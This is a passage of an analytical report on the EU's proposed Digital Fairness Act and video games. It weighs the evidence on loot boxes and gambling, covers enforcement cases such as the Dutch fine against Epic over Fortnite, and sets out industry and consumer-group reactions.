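### Why the link doesn't show the cause

Loot boxes could lead people to gamble by getting them used to unpredictable rewards. But Palmer and colleagues acknowledge that people who already gamble may also seek out loot boxes because they like games of chance. A trait such as impulsiveness could also lead people both to gamble and to buy loot boxes.

Loot box buyers can have a higher rate of gambling problems than non-buyers even if loot boxes cause none of those problems. Consider a hypothetical game with 10,000 players, of whom 2,000 are impulsive. Of the 2,000 impulsive players, 50% buy loot boxes and 20% have a gambling problem. Of the other 8,000, 10% buy loot boxes and 2% have a gambling problem. Within each group, buyers and non-buyers are equally likely to have a problem. Overall, 216 of the 1,800 buyers (12%) have a gambling problem, compared with 344 of the 8,200 non-buyers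 (about 4%), so the rate among buyers is almost three times as high.

Surveys on loot boxes and gambling can partly adjust for traits such as impulsivity by measuring them. Wardle and Zendle (2021), in *Loot Boxes, Gambling, and Problem Gambling Among Young People*, used data on 3,549 people aged 16 to 24 in Great Britain that covered impulsivity and 17 forms of gambling. But researchers can adjust only for traits they have measured, and a single survey is a poor way to find out whether buying loot boxes or gambling came first. In 2022 the UK government concluded that loot boxes were associated with gambling harm but that a causal relationship had not been established, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections* (2026).

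BEUC calls loot boxes a gateway to gambling, which assumes that buying them leads people to gamble. If gamblers seek out loot boxes instead, the gateway claim is wrong, but people who already struggle to control their gambling still spend the most on them. This would be a good reason to protect adults, but a weaker reason for a ban that covers only minors.

### Whether buyers start gambling later

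Studies that follow the same people over time can show whether buying loot boxes or gambling came first. Brooks and Clark (2023) followed people aged 18 to 25 from the UK, North America and Australia. Of those who didn't gamble at the start, 11.3% did so six months later, and those who had spent more on loot boxes were more likely to have started. Spending on items that players choose directly was not linked to starting to gamble. González-Cabrera and colleagues found something similar among Spanish adolescents, the age group that the EU's ban would protect. Those who used loot boxes more at the start gambled more online six months later and had more symptoms of problem gambling.

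Palmer and colleagues repeated the first study in the Canadian province of British Columbia. They recruited mainly through Reddit, which brought in bots and unreliable answers, and had to discard 60% of the initial responses. That left 83 people who said they didn't gamble. Of these, 54 answered again after six months, and seven had started gambling. Neither loot box spending nor a questionnaire on risky loot box use significantly predicted who would start. Each doubling of loot box spending raised the estimated odds of starting by 31%, but the plausible range ran from a 10% decrease to a 120% increase.

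The researchers then used a Bayesian analysis to combine their data with the first study's results. They found moderate evidence that the link was real, with the odds of starting to gamble rising 27% for each doubling of spending. This isn't an independent confirmation, because the first study supplied the starting assumptions and seven new gamblers were too few to change them much. If the 27% figure is right, a player who spends eight times as much as another has about twice the odds of starting to gamble, so a 10% chance would become about 19%.

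The new study did find a significant link between loot box spending and the amount people later spent on gambling. Each doubling of loot box spending was associated with roughly 36% more gambling spending, or 16% in the combined analysis. But the researchers did not measure harm from gambling. Of the 83 people classed as non-gamblers, 35 had gambled at some point in the past, so some of the seven may have been returning to gambling. People who dropped out of the study had typically spent twice as much on loot boxes as those who stayed, so the study lost many of the heavier spenders, who were the most relevant to its question.

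Even a perfect study of this kind would struggle to show that loot boxes lead to gambling, because the law generally lets people buy loot boxes years before they may gamble. Someone who enjoys taking chances will probably try loot boxes first, even if these have no effect on later gambling. The comparison with direct purchases makes it less likely that the link exists simply because loot box buyers have more money or spend it more freely, but it doesn't rule out an existing taste for risk. Palmer and colleagues want experiments to test the causal claim.

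### A game that dropped its loot boxes

The closest thing to an experiment comes from *Heroes of the Storm*, an online battle game from which the publisher removed loot boxes. *Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed* compares what 112 players spent in the game before and after the change:

| Group | Players | Average spending before | Average spending after |
|---|---|---|---|
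| No gambling problem | 59 | $8.47 | $8.47 |
| Low risk | 29 | $11.37 | $6.58 |
| Moderate risk | 9 | $21.11 | $38.88 |
| Problem gamblers | 15 | $83.86 | $48.46 |

Before the change, the 15 problem gamblers accounted for about 55% of the group's spending. Their average spending then fell by 42%, while spending by players without a gambling problem did not change. A ban that mainly reduced spending by the people at greatest risk would be close to ideal.

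But 15 people are very few, and the nine at moderate risk spent more after the change, though not significantly. The result for problem gamblers is only just significant, and with four groups to test, there is almost a one in five chance that at least one would look significant by accident. However, a separate test also found that the groups had changed differently. Without a similar game that kept its loot boxes for comparison, it's hard to know whether the heaviest spenders would have cut back anyway.

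### How many children buy loot boxes

The UK's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport announced on 4 December 2026 that 45% of nearly 2,500 children in a government-commissioned survey had spent money on loot boxes. PUBLIC's *Lootboxes* (2026) describes the study, in which the research firm and its partners surveyed 2,493 pupils in schools and 2,331 adults, observed 20 people remotely and analysed loot box features in a sample of 20.

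Far more children reported buying loot boxes or related items than parents said their children had bought. PUBLIC was even more worried by how much the children said they spent each week. The parents and children came from separate samples, so the study couldn't compare children's answers with those of their own parents. Still, the gap is hard to explain unless many parents don't know about the purchases or don't recognise them as loot boxes. The surveys may also have included some purchases that don't involve chance, since they covered "related items".

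The percentage depends heavily on whom researchers ask and how. Palmer and colleagues cite a health survey in British Columbia in which 20% of 11- to 16-year-olds had bought a loot box in the previous 12 months, less than half the British figure. Neither survey covers the EU. The Commission had finished its own survey of children by September 2026. Writing that month in *A Closer Look at Game Monetization*, Spensberger (2026) expected the Commission to follow up with rules on spending and on designs that keep people playing.

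The British results cast doubt on rules that depend on parents. Parental controls are widely available and most parents know of them, but a third of parents lack even a basic understanding of loot boxes. Many parents buy loot boxes for their children, and far fewer have agreed a spending limit. Under the DFA, some parents would decide whether their children could use paid currency, and many might approve it as readily as they buy loot boxes today.

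The choice between a spending cap and a ban also depends on how unevenly children spend. In a hypothetical class of 100 pupils, 40 spend €5 a month on loot boxes, five spend €80 and the rest spend nothing. Those five account for €400 of the €600 total. A monthly cap of €20 per child would halve the total without affecting the other 40 buyers, whereas a ban would stop all 45 from buying. In the small *Heroes of the Storm* sample, the 15 problem gamblers accounted for more than half of the spending, but children may differ, since many have little money of their own. If most young buyers spend only a few euros, the case for a ban has to rest more on the risk of later gambling than on the money spent.

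### Gambling law in Belgium and the Netherlands

Belgium's gambling regulator announced in 2018 that paid loot boxes were illegal games of chance and that companies had to remove them. Nintendo, EA, Valve and Psyonix stopped selling them in Belgium, according to MCV's *Belgium isn’t enforcing loot box ban, claims research study*, and Activision Blizzard kept one of its games off the Belgian market. Most mobile publishers seem to have kept selling them. Leon Xiao (2023) reports in *The Belgian ‘ban’ on loot boxes did NOT work* that 82 of the country's 100 highest-grossing iPhone games still sold loot boxes for real money in mid-2022.

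A year earlier, *What are the odds?* had found loot boxes in 77 of the top 100 iPhone games in the UK, which had no ban. The comparison reflects badly on the Belgian ban, but it probably understates the ban's effect because Belgium's top 100 favours games that ignored it. A game that removes its loot boxes is likely to earn less and may drop off the list, and a game that leaves the country will certainly do so.

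In *Loot boxes remain prevalent in Belgium despite their “ban”* (2022), Karhulahti, who oversaw the peer review of Xiao's study, also questioned what counts as selling a loot box. Xiao had included the mobile game *Wild Rift*, in which players could buy a season pass with paid currency, earn special energy by playing and spend that energy on random boxes. A stricter definition would lower the figure of 82. The same question about such indirect purchases would arise under Article 15 of the DFA.

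Karhulahti also warned against calling the ban ineffective so soon. Finland has required cyclists to wear helmets since 2003 without fining those who don't, and the share who wear one has slowly risen from 35% to 60%. A law without enforcement is likely to work less well on publishers, because they lose money when they remove loot boxes, while cyclists have a reason of their own to wear a helmet.

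In December 2024 the regulator admitted that the ban had "proved difficult to enforce" and concluded that such a ban was "not desirable", according to *Video games with illegal loot boxes are widely advertised on social media*. A month later, an Antwerp court held in a case against Apple that paid loot boxes were illegal in Belgium. It also referred questions to the European Court of Justice, but the parties settled, so that court never ruled.

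Xiao and Lund (2025), in *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation*, attribute the non-enforcement to a lack of resources. A regulator staffed to supervise traditional gambling companies can't also check thousands of games, many of them from small studios abroad. The DFA would make consumer authorities responsible for enforcement and cover a market that few publishers could afford to leave, but someone would still have to inspect the games.

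The Dutch gambling authority ran into a different problem, the legal definition of gambling. It imposed a €10 million penalty on Electronic Arts over the card packs in *FIFA*, the predecessor of *EA Sports FC*. In March 2022 the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, overturned the penalty. The judges found that the packs weren't a separate game of chance because they were part of a football game that was mainly one of skill. Article 15 would avoid this argument because an authority would have to show only that players pay for a random reward, not that this is gambling.

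### Whether companies disclose the odds

Publishers already have to disclose odds in several places. Apple requires it of every iPhone game that sells random items, as *Beneath the label* explains, and China and South Korea require it by law. Rating bodies such as PEGI also require a warning label on games that contain loot boxes. Researchers have checked how well companies follow these rules:

| Where and when | Rule | Result among the popular games checked |
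|---|---|---|
| UK, 2021 | Apple's rule on odds | 36% of games with loot boxes showed no odds |
| China | Legal duty to show odds | Most games made the odds hard to find |
| Google Play | Rating bodies' warning label | 71% of games with loot boxes had no label |
| UK, 2024 | Industry's own principles | 8.6% of games with loot boxes consistently showed the odds for all of them |
| South Korea, 2024 | Legal duty, actively enforced | Better compliance than under self-regulation |

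The 2024 British test was the most thorough. The UK trade body Ukie had published 11 principles in July 2023 and given companies a year to adopt them. Xiao and Lund tested three of the principles by playing each of the top 100 iPhone games for an hour, posing as a 17-year-old. Of the games with loot boxes, 23.5% disclosed them, and none asked for a parent's explicit consent before letting a minor buy one. The researchers gave Ukie and Apple their evidence before the deadline, but the non-compliant games remained so for months.

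In 2024, a British game passed only if it disclosed the odds of all the loot boxes the researchers found. This was a stricter standard than in 2021, so the two figures don't show that British games got worse. The figures for less popular games are probably even lower, because earlier studies had already embarrassed the companies behind some of the biggest games into complying.

Evidence from South Korea suggests that companies can do better at disclosing loot box odds when the law requires it. *Better than industry self-regulation* examined the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games there in March and April 2024, just after the new disclosure law took effect. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below about $72,000, so it spares hobbyists while covering any game likely to reach the top 100. Chinese law also required disclosure, but companies hid the odds, so enforcement and precise rules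 on where the odds must appear probably matter more than whether the law requires disclosure.

Xiao and Lund also point out that nobody has measured whether the industry's voluntary measures reduce harm. They say companies could easily have tested this, for example by showing prominent odds only to a random selection of players. The audits show that many companies won't disclose odds unless somebody makes them, but they don't show whether players who see the odds buy fewer boxes.

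### The estimate of €13.7 billion

The Commission expects the whole proposal to prevent €13.7 billion of harm each year, or about €30 for each person in the EU. Harm of this kind is usually estimated by multiplying the number of people who have a problem by their average loss, then adding the value of their time. For example, suppose ten million people a year each lose €20 on a subscription they couldn't cancel and spend an hour trying to cancel it. If an hour is worth €15, the harm is €350 million, of which €150 million is time.

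The result depends heavily on how many people have the problem. The law firm Wiggin (2024) noted that the Commission based the harm estimates in its 2024 Fitness Check mainly on limited opinion data, using the problems people perceived as a proxy for the rate of complaints. If the new estimate uses similar data, it is at best a rough guide to the scale of the harm.

Domínguez de Olazábal reports the €13.7 billion only as a total for all the measures, so it can't be used to justify any single game rule. Calculating a share for games would also be unusually difficult. A player who spends €50 on card packs and enjoys opening them hasn't suffered €50 of harm. Measuring the harm would require estimating how much less the player would have spent if they had fully understood the odds, or had not been pressured to keep buying. Time is even harder to value, because one player may regret the kind of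 evening that another bought the game to have.

### Which rules have the best support

The evidence is strongest for requiring studios to disclose loot box odds. Voluntary rules have failed repeatedly, and disclosure costs honest studios little. It is unknown whether disclosing odds, or showing real-money prices for items sold in in-game currency, reduces spending, but buyers have a good claim to know what they are paying for either way.

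There is moderate evidence for banning the sale of loot boxes to minors. The link between loot boxes and problem gambling is well established, including among teenagers, and two larger follow-up studies found that loot box use came before gambling. None of this proves that loot boxes cause gambling, and the small Canadian study couldn't confirm the effect on its own. Parliament and the Council could still reasonably ban the sales as a precaution against a suspected risk, since children lose little if they can't buy random costumes.

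The research arguably supports stronger protection for adults than the proposal offers. Most of it concerns people over 18, and it suggests that problem gamblers account for a disproportionate share of spending. Problem gamblers spent less in *Heroes of the Storm* after the game removed loot boxes for everyone, but under the DFA they would have to turn the boxes off themselves.

The ban on pay-to-win and pay-to-progress purchases has the least research support. BEUC groups pay-to-win with loot boxes as a gateway to gambling, but in both studies by Clark's team, direct purchases didn't predict who would start gambling once the researchers accounted for loot box spending. Palmer and colleagues, however, mention other research that links in-game spending in general to gambling harm. Direct purchases also include costumes, so a study of paid advantages alone might find something different. For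 now, the ban rests mainly on the moral objection to creating obstacles and then charging children to get past them, an objection that doesn't depend on a link with gambling.

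## Enforcement, fines and the steps before the rules apply

The DFA would need authorities with enough staff to enforce it, which Belgium's loot box ban lacked. National consumer authorities, which already enforce the UCPD, would do most of this work, but each can act only in its own country. The Commission helps them coordinate cross-border cases but can't enforce the rules itself, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). Freshfields reports that the Fitness Check often found that EU law already covered the practices people complained about, but that member states enforced it unevenly or too little.

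### The Dutch fine over *Fortnite*

The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) fined Epic Games €1,125,000 for treating children unfairly in *Fortnite*. ACM gives 2024 as the year of the fine, but its *Decision of the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets* (2023) is dated 18 December 2023. The decision covers three practices that ACM officials recorded between December 2020 and December 2021.

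Epic put 24-hour countdown timers next to sets of items based on other companies' characters. Officials recorded 60 such sets, and half stayed on sale after the 24 hours ended. The officials counted the days for 14 of them, and the average was 15. A child who saw two hours left on the timer might therefore hurry to buy something that would still be on sale the following week.

Epic also told children directly to buy. Its advertisements had yellow, preselected buttons with labels such as "Get it now" and "Grab it", while the button for closing the screen was blue and at the bottom.

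In the main part of the shop, the timer was accurate but the offer was confusing. Epic showed 30 to 90 of its thousands of items at a time and replaced some of them every night, so a child who played after school had until bedtime to decide. Epic didn't say which items would go or when they might return, and labels such as "rare" and "epic" mostly reflected the price. ACM called this combination a dark pattern.

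| Practice | Rule | What ACM had to show | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False timers | List of practices that are always unfair | The timers gave a false deadline to prompt quick purchases | €562,500 fine |
| Direct appeals to buy | The same list | Advertisements urged children to buy | €562,500 fine |
| Confusing offer under time pressure | General ban on unfair practices | Epic took too little care, and children might buy things they otherwise wouldn't | Binding instruction |

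The instruction gave Epic until 10 June 2024 to show when each item would leave the shop and to allow children more than 24 hours to decide. Epic complied, according to ACM's *Ruling of the District Court of Rotterdam*.

ACM first had to establish that *Fortnite* was aimed at children. It pointed to the cartoon style, the toys and school supplies sold under the game's name, and the PEGI 12 label. Epic replied that it didn't set the label, but ACM thought this made no difference to whether Epic could foresee that children would play. ACM treated the rating as one clue among several, which is also how Petrov describes its role under the DFA. ACM also had evidence from a survey of parents, in which 27% of Dutch children had played the game in 2021 and 37% of those had bought something in it, or about one Dutch child in ten.

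On 14 January 2026, the District Court of Rotterdam rejected Epic's appeal on every point. Epic hadn't contested the false timers or the size of the fines. It had argued, among other things, that "children" in the ban on direct appeals meant only those under 14. ACM says the court agreed with its age limit of 18. *Dutch court upholds Fortnite fine for UCPD violations* (2026), a legal commentary, describes a narrower ruling, in which the court held that the difference between younger and older children might affect the amount of a fine but not whether Epic had broken the law.

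The court also held that ACM only had to make a plausible case that the shop would change what children bought, not prove that it had. Epic could still appeal to the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, and according to the commentary it might, because it seemed to want a precedent against ACM's reading of the law.

In May 2019, ACM learned of the research that prompted its investigation. The first court ruling came almost seven years later, when many of the children who had seen the false timers were already adults.

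### When a breach is unfair in itself

Any breach of the new digital fairness chapter would be unfair in itself under Article 5(4)(c) of the proposal, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. Regulators would not have to show that the practice could distort consumers' choices, as is already the case for practices on the UCPD's list of those that are always unfair. The *Fortnite* case shows how much work this can save. ACM relied on a dozen studies of scarcity, impulse buying and children's decisions to show that the game's confusing shop could distort children's choices. Epic disputed nearly all of them, and ACM had to answer its objections study by study.

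Proving that a price label is missing would not require such research, and a few screenshots might be enough. It would be similarly easy to prove that a loot box has no stated odds or no off switch.

Other rules would still lead to long arguments. Under Article 10, an authority that objected to a shop like Epic's would need much the same evidence as today, unless the design matched one of the blacklisted patterns. In a case about paid advantages, nobody would have to prove harm, but the studio could argue for years about whether the game's difficulty was artificial. The new approach would therefore help most where Parliament and the Council write a precise rule.

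The general ban would remain for everything the new chapter doesn't cover, and a change in Article 5(3) could make it more useful for protecting adults. The UCPD protects consumers who are vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, and the proposal adds people whose judgement suffers because of a serious "misfortune or circumstance". Sibony and colleagues read this as recognising that vulnerability can come from someone's personal situation. An authority might use the new wording to protect an adult with a gambling problem, particularly if the publisher's records showed the player spending €2,000 a month on card packs and the publisher responded with special offers.

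### What the Commission and national authorities could fine

Article 30(4) would let the Commission investigate and punish "widespread infringements with a Union dimension". The existing cooperation regulation defines these as practices that harm consumers in at least two thirds of the member states, which together have at least two thirds of the EU's population. If the new regulation keeps that definition, a case would have to involve at least 18 countries. An infringement in any of the big mobile games would qualify, but a small studio with players only in Germany and Austria would deal only with national authorities.

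Article 35 would let the Commission fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It would also require each member state to set a maximum fine for coordinated cross-border cases of at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned, or at least €2 million if nobody can establish that turnover.

If a studio has a worldwide turnover of €1 billion, including €200 million from the countries concerned, the Commission could fine it up to €60 million (6% of €1 billion). The maximum fine under national law would have to be at least €8 million (4% of €200 million).

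| Studio | Commission's maximum | Lowest maximum that national law may set |
|---|---|---|
| €1 billion worldwide, €200 million in the countries concerned | €60 million | €8 million |
| €1 billion, all of it in the countries concerned | €60 million | €40 million |

The Commission's limit is 7.5 times the national figure for the first studio and 1.5 times for the second. The change would matter most for companies that earn most of their money elsewhere, such as large American and Asian publishers.

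A member state may allow fines above €8 million. Dutch law already let ACM fine Epic up to €900,000 or 10% of its turnover for each violation, whichever was higher. If a country applied 10% to the €200 million in the example, the maximum fine would be €20 million.

Actual fines can be far below any of these limits. ACM fined Epic €562,500 for each violation, three quarters of the way up the €300,000 to €650,000 range in its fining rules. For a studio with €1 billion in turnover, Epic's total fine would be about 0.1% of annual turnover. If the practice had brought in more than that, the studio would still have made money from it after paying the fine. A 6% limit would change this only if the Commission were willing to impose fines near it.

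The Commission's new role depends on both the DFA and the new cooperation regulation. The blog places the 6% limit in the DFA, while EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026) places it in the cooperation regulation, which contains the procedure the Commission would have to follow. If Parliament and the Council adopted only the DFA, national authorities could enforce the game rules, but the Commission would presumably have no procedure for doing so. The cooperation regulation would also set deadlines for the main steps in national authorities' joint cases. Such deadlines might have led to quicker action against companies that didn't follow the CPC Network's 2025 principles.

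### Studios outside the EU

The European Commission notes in its memorandum that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already applies to any trader that targets consumers in the EU. A publisher based outside the EU, such as a studio in Dundee that sells gems to German players in euros, therefore has to follow it and would also have to follow the Digital Fairness Act.

Enforcement is harder when the company has no office, staff or bank account in the EU. An authority may struggle even to get a reply. The new cooperation regulation would therefore require non-EU companies to appoint a legal representative in the EU, who would have to cooperate with national authorities and the Commission.

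A representative gives authorities someone to contact but doesn't guarantee that the company will pay. If a studio's money and managers are all in a country that won't collect EU fines, authorities might have to turn to the app stores that carry its games. Most large publishers already have European subsidiaries, so the duty would mainly affect small foreign studios. None of the published summaries mentions an exemption for them.

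### The complaint about double regulation

The German trade association game accuses the Commission of burdening games with double regulation. CCIA Europe (2025), which represents large technology companies, had warned a year earlier against "duplication" of existing laws such as the DSA and the EU's data protection rules.

The DSA and the DFA largely avoid overlap on dark patterns. Article 25 of the DSA bans manipulative interfaces on online platforms, in much the same words as Article 10 of the DFA, but it doesn't apply to practices that the UCPD covers. Under the Commission's proposal, references to the UCPD in other laws would become references to the DFA, so Article 10 rather than Article 25 would apply if a game manipulated players into a purchase. The DFA's ban on profiling-based advertising to minors also exempts platforms already subject to the DSA's ban.

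The industry has a better case on the protection of minors. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors under the DSA already cover virtual currencies and in-app purchases. They aren't binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform has done enough. A game such as *Roblox*, in which players publish their own creations, could have to satisfy both laws. The DSA requires appropriate and proportionate measures, whereas Article 14 of the DFA would specifically require in-game currency to be off by default for minors. A platform could persuade the authorities that its spending controls were proportionate and still break Article 14 because the currency was on when a 13-year-old first logged in.

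The DSA also allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. EU law limits how far authorities can punish a company twice for the same conduct, but it doesn't rule out parallel proceedings, and the company would have to pay lawyers for both. The KIDS Act could add a third set of rules for the same game.

Most mobile studios have much less reason to object, because a game where players don't publish content is unlikely to count as an online platform. EUbusiness reports that the simplification directive would also reduce the information these studios must give before repeat in-app purchases.

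The Fitness Check's findings support a different objection, that the EU should enforce its existing law before writing more. CCIA Europe put stronger enforcement first among its recommendations. But authorities enforce the current law too little partly because its general rules take so much work to apply, as the *Fortnite* case shows. A precise rule requiring games to show prices would let the same number of officials check many more games.

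### The path through Parliament and the Council

The proposal follows the EU's ordinary legislative procedure:

1. A parliamentary committee prepares amendments under the lead of one member, the rapporteur, and Parliament settles its position.
2. The member states' governments agree on their own position in the Council.
3. Negotiators from both institutions work out a common text with the Commission's help, and Parliament and the Council each vote on it.
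4. The law enters into force, normally 20 days after its publication, and companies have to comply 12 months later.

On 12 November 2026, the day after the Commission published its proposal, neither Parliament nor the Council had taken a position, according to the blog. Parliament's Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection is the most likely to lead the work, and Electron Libre reports that the committee held a first hearing on the subject on 26 January 2026. Kim van Sparrentak will negotiate for the Greens, but early coverage of the proposal doesn't name a rapporteur. The Stop Killing Games campaign, which wants publishers to keep the games they have sold playable, is seeking amendments.

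Before the proposal came out, the law firm Taylor Wessing expected final adoption in late 2027. That would be quick for a law this broad and this contested. The DSA took 22 months, from December 2020 to October 2022. If the DFA takes as long, its rules won't apply until the autumn of 2029:

| Assumption | Adoption | Rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor Wessing's forecast | Late 2027 | Around the end of 2028 |
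| As long as the DSA took | September 2028 | October 2029 |

Parliament's elections in mid-2029 give the negotiators a reason to finish before then.

The blog describes the 12 months in Article 40 as short for a law that would require interface changes across the whole consumer internet. The DSA gave most platforms 15 months. Adding euro prices to a game's shop shouldn't take a year, but separating minors from adults, rebalancing a game that depends on paid advantages and building a parental approval system could easily take longer, especially if the studio has to wait for an app store to supply players' ages. Parliament and the Council could set an early date for the price labels and a later one for the other rules. Studios can also start work as soon as the negotiators agree on a text, some months before the law enters into force.

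Until the DFA applies, authorities have to use the current law, so the actions that the CPC Network opened against nine game companies in September 2026 will proceed under the UCPD. The Dutch ruling may help the authorities in those cases, although it doesn't bind courts in other countries. The ruling should also remain useful once the DFA applies, because the DFA would keep both the general ban on unfair practices and the list of always unfair practices that ACM based its decision on.

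## How the games industry and consumer groups responded

Within hours of the Commission's announcement on 11 November 2026, Europe's two main games trade bodies said the proposal would be "game over for the European games industry". The consumer organisation BEUC had backed the proposal a day earlier, although it had asked for much stricter rules.

### What the industry objects to

Video Games Europe and the EGDF called the proposal "unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate" in a joint statement quoted by Mobilegamer.biz. They predict the proposal would "cripple the competitiveness" of Europe's games industry and leave millions of players with fewer games and less choice, without making them safer.

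The two bodies want an "urgent reassessment" based on proportionality, growth and consumer empowerment. In the quoted passages, they don't say which rules they could accept or how they would reword the others, so the statement is effective as a protest but not much help to a member of Parliament drafting amendments.

Video Games Europe had sounded more conciliatory a year earlier. Its *Statement on EP INI Proposal on Protection of Minors* (2025) welcomed Parliament's support for PEGI ratings and asked for a Digital Fairness Act "workable for both consumers and our industry". Shortly before the proposal for the Act came out, the group joined 21 other organisations in an open letter against excessive regulation, according to GamesMarket. This may be the industry letter Video Games Europe says it co-signed, which asked commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Michael McGrath to change course in line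 with the EU's promises of simplification.

In a press release, the German trade association game criticizes double regulation and legal uncertainty and warns of a "massive weakening" of European companies' international competitiveness.

Ilkka Paananen, the head of Supercell, wrote that the act "promises to protect European consumers" but that he believes "it would hurt them". He argues that a small minority of players pays for the games that everyone else plays for free, so making it harder for that minority to pay would mean "fewer free games for everyone". Todd Green of King complained that parts of the proposal "add further uncertainty rather than resolving it". He expects "dramatic consequences" for Europe's mobile studios, many of which are small and independent.

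Mobilegamer.biz notes that both men run companies that the EU's consumer authorities targeted in September over how they sell in-game currency. This gives them an unusually direct interest in the outcome, but Paananen's basic reasoning is sound. If paying players spend less, some free games will no longer cover their costs. How many games that affects depends on how much revenue the rules would remove.

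### How much revenue is at stake

None of the quoted industry statements estimates that loss. An estimate would need at least three numbers: the share of revenue from minors, the share from purchases the law would ban for them, and the share of the lost spending that would move to other items. Publishers can work out part of the first from players' birth dates and the second from their sales records, but they would have to guess or test the third.

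Steininger (2026), in *EGDF and VGE Release Major Report on Europe*, reports that the EU has 6,600 studios, with over 95,000 employees and a combined turnover of €24 billion. This turnover is a poor guide to how much revenue the act puts at risk. It presumably includes games sold for a single price and sales to players in America and Asia, which the act wouldn't cover. It leaves out what foreign publishers earn from players in the EU, which the act would cover. Video Games Europe's *All About Games* (2026) announces that the trade bodies EGDF and VGE have extended their market data from five countries to 16, but the wider data won't show how much revenue is at risk unless they separate minors' spending from adults'.

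A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the missing numbers. A studio earns €10 million a year from a free game, all of it in the EU, and has costs of €8 million. Loot boxes and paid advantages bring in 60% of the revenue, and costumes bring in the other 40%. Minors account for 10% of spending and buy the same mix of items as adults.

| What happens under the act | Lost revenue | Annual result |
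|---|---|---|
| The studio stops selling the banned items to minors, but can identify only half of them | €0.3 million | €1.7 million profit |
| It identifies all minors | €0.6 million | €1.4 million profit |
| It removes the items for everyone, and players move half of that spending to costumes | €3 million | €1 million loss |
| It removes the items for everyone, and no spending moves | €6 million | €4 million loss |

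"Game over" would fairly describe the last case but not the first two. The studio loses ten times as much by removing the items for everyone as by removing them only for minors. So the industry's most alarming prediction depends mainly on its reading of PEGI labels, under which nearly every game would count as directed at children, and on whether such a game could still sell these items to adults. Parliament and the Council could settle both points without giving up the bans.

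The example leaves out the effect of price labels, off switches and parents who refuse to approve a currency. It also assumes that minors don't spend much, which would be wrong for a game popular with teenagers. If minors accounted for 40% of revenue, even a ban that affected only them would cost this studio €2.4 million and put it at a loss.

### Whether small European studios would suffer most

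In a debate that PocketGamer.biz published a year before the proposal, the marketing consultant Matej Lancaric predicted that such a law would hurt small and mid-sized studios and benefit large global publishers, which can afford lawyers and separate regional versions. PocketGamer.biz's *The games industry should absolutely be sitting up and paying attention* contains no figures for this prediction, but simple arithmetic supports the claim that a studio's size would matter.

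The industry's annual turnover averages about €3.6 million per studio. If legal advice and changes to a game's shop cost €100,000, the average studio would spend nearly 3% of its annual turnover on them. A publisher with a turnover of €1 billion could spend 50 times as much and use only 0.5%. The typical studio's turnover is probably well below the average, because a few very large companies raise the average.

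The Scottish Games Network expects even studios without aggressive monetisation to pay for legal reviews, new disclosures on store pages and audits of their interfaces. It also mentions a right for consumers to reach a human customer service representative, which would be a burden for a three-person studio running an online game. But a small studio that sells a €15 puzzle game with no in-game shop would have little to change. Green counts just over 1,000 mobile studios, so the businesses most exposed to the game rules are probably a minority of the 6,600, though some PC and console studios also sell in-game currency.

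The claim that European studios would suffer more than foreign ones is weaker. The act would apply to any company that sells to players in the EU, so a Finnish studio and a Californian one would face the same bans in Germany, and both could keep selling loot boxes to American teenagers. European studios would be worse off only to the extent that they rely more on European players. If the rules cost every studio 6% of its EU revenue, a studio that earns 60% of its revenue in the EU would lose 3.6% of its total revenue, and one that earns 20% there would lose 1.2%.

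Even this gap could disappear if the big online stores enforce the strictest rules worldwide instead of handling separate versions for the EU, as the Scottish Games Network expects. Both studios would then lose 6%, which would hurt each of them but wouldn't put the European one at a disadvantage. One of the fixed costs would favour EU studios, because only companies based outside the EU, such as a small developer in Dundee, would have to appoint and pay for a legal representative there.

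Other figures in the debate are supported by even less evidence. John Wright, chief executive of the mobile studio Turborilla, told PocketGamer.biz that 98% of parents monitor and restrict their children's gaming, but added that this was his opinion. The British government's survey in December found that a third of parents lack even a basic understanding of loot boxes.

### What BEUC asked for and what it would get

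BEUC supported the proposal on 10 November, when only a leaked draft was in circulation. In its press release, *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, director general Agustín Reyna calls the act "a much-needed tool" for giving people back control of the time and money they spend online. He asks Parliament and the Council to "stand firm behind the proposal's objective". The press release criticises opaque virtual currencies but doesn't mention loot boxes.

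BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act*, its checklist from March 2026, had been far more demanding. Here are the demands that matter most for games, next to what published accounts say about the proposal:

| BEUC's demand | The proposal |
|---|---|
| Show in-app prices in real currency | Yes, for items sold in paid currency |
| Confirm the 14-day right of withdrawal for in-app purchases | No rule reported |
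| Ban paid in-game currencies | No, but off by default for minors |
| Ban paid loot boxes | Only for minors; odds and an off switch for everyone |
| Ban pay-to-win | Only for minors |
| Ban dark patterns in general and list the common ones | Yes, with ten listed designs |
| Disable addictive design by default | No, an off switch instead |
| Let consumers cancel automatic renewals with a button and a month's notice | Partly; cancelling must be as easy as signing up |
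| Recognise that any consumer can be vulnerable online | Partly; adds people in serious personal difficulty |
| Require fairness by design and by default | No rule reported |
| Ban unfair practices regardless of the harm they cause | Partly; authorities needn't prove harm for breaches of the new chapter |
| Make companies prove compliance once consumers signal a problem | No rule reported |
| Consider a ban on advertising based on tracking or profiling | Only for minors |

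BEUC would get two of these 13 demands more or less in full and six in part. Its remaining demands, on matters such as ticket resale and AI systems that make contracts, have little to do with games.

The table shows that BEUC and the industry are unhappy with different parts of the proposal. BEUC asked for three bans on in-game purchases, and the Commission rejected all three for adults. The trade bodies mainly criticize the rules for minors and how these could end up applying to everyone else. A clause stating that a PEGI label alone never makes a game "directed at minors" would address much of the industry's complaint without giving up much that BEUC wanted, because its proposed bans would have applied regardless of age.

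BEUC has more reason to be disappointed about in-game currencies than its press release suggests. Five days before the release, its staff members Lo and Mora had called for binding rules that "go further than existing principles", meaning the ones the consumer authorities published in 2025. The proposal would make the principles' price label mandatory but, judging by published accounts, leaves out much of their other advice.

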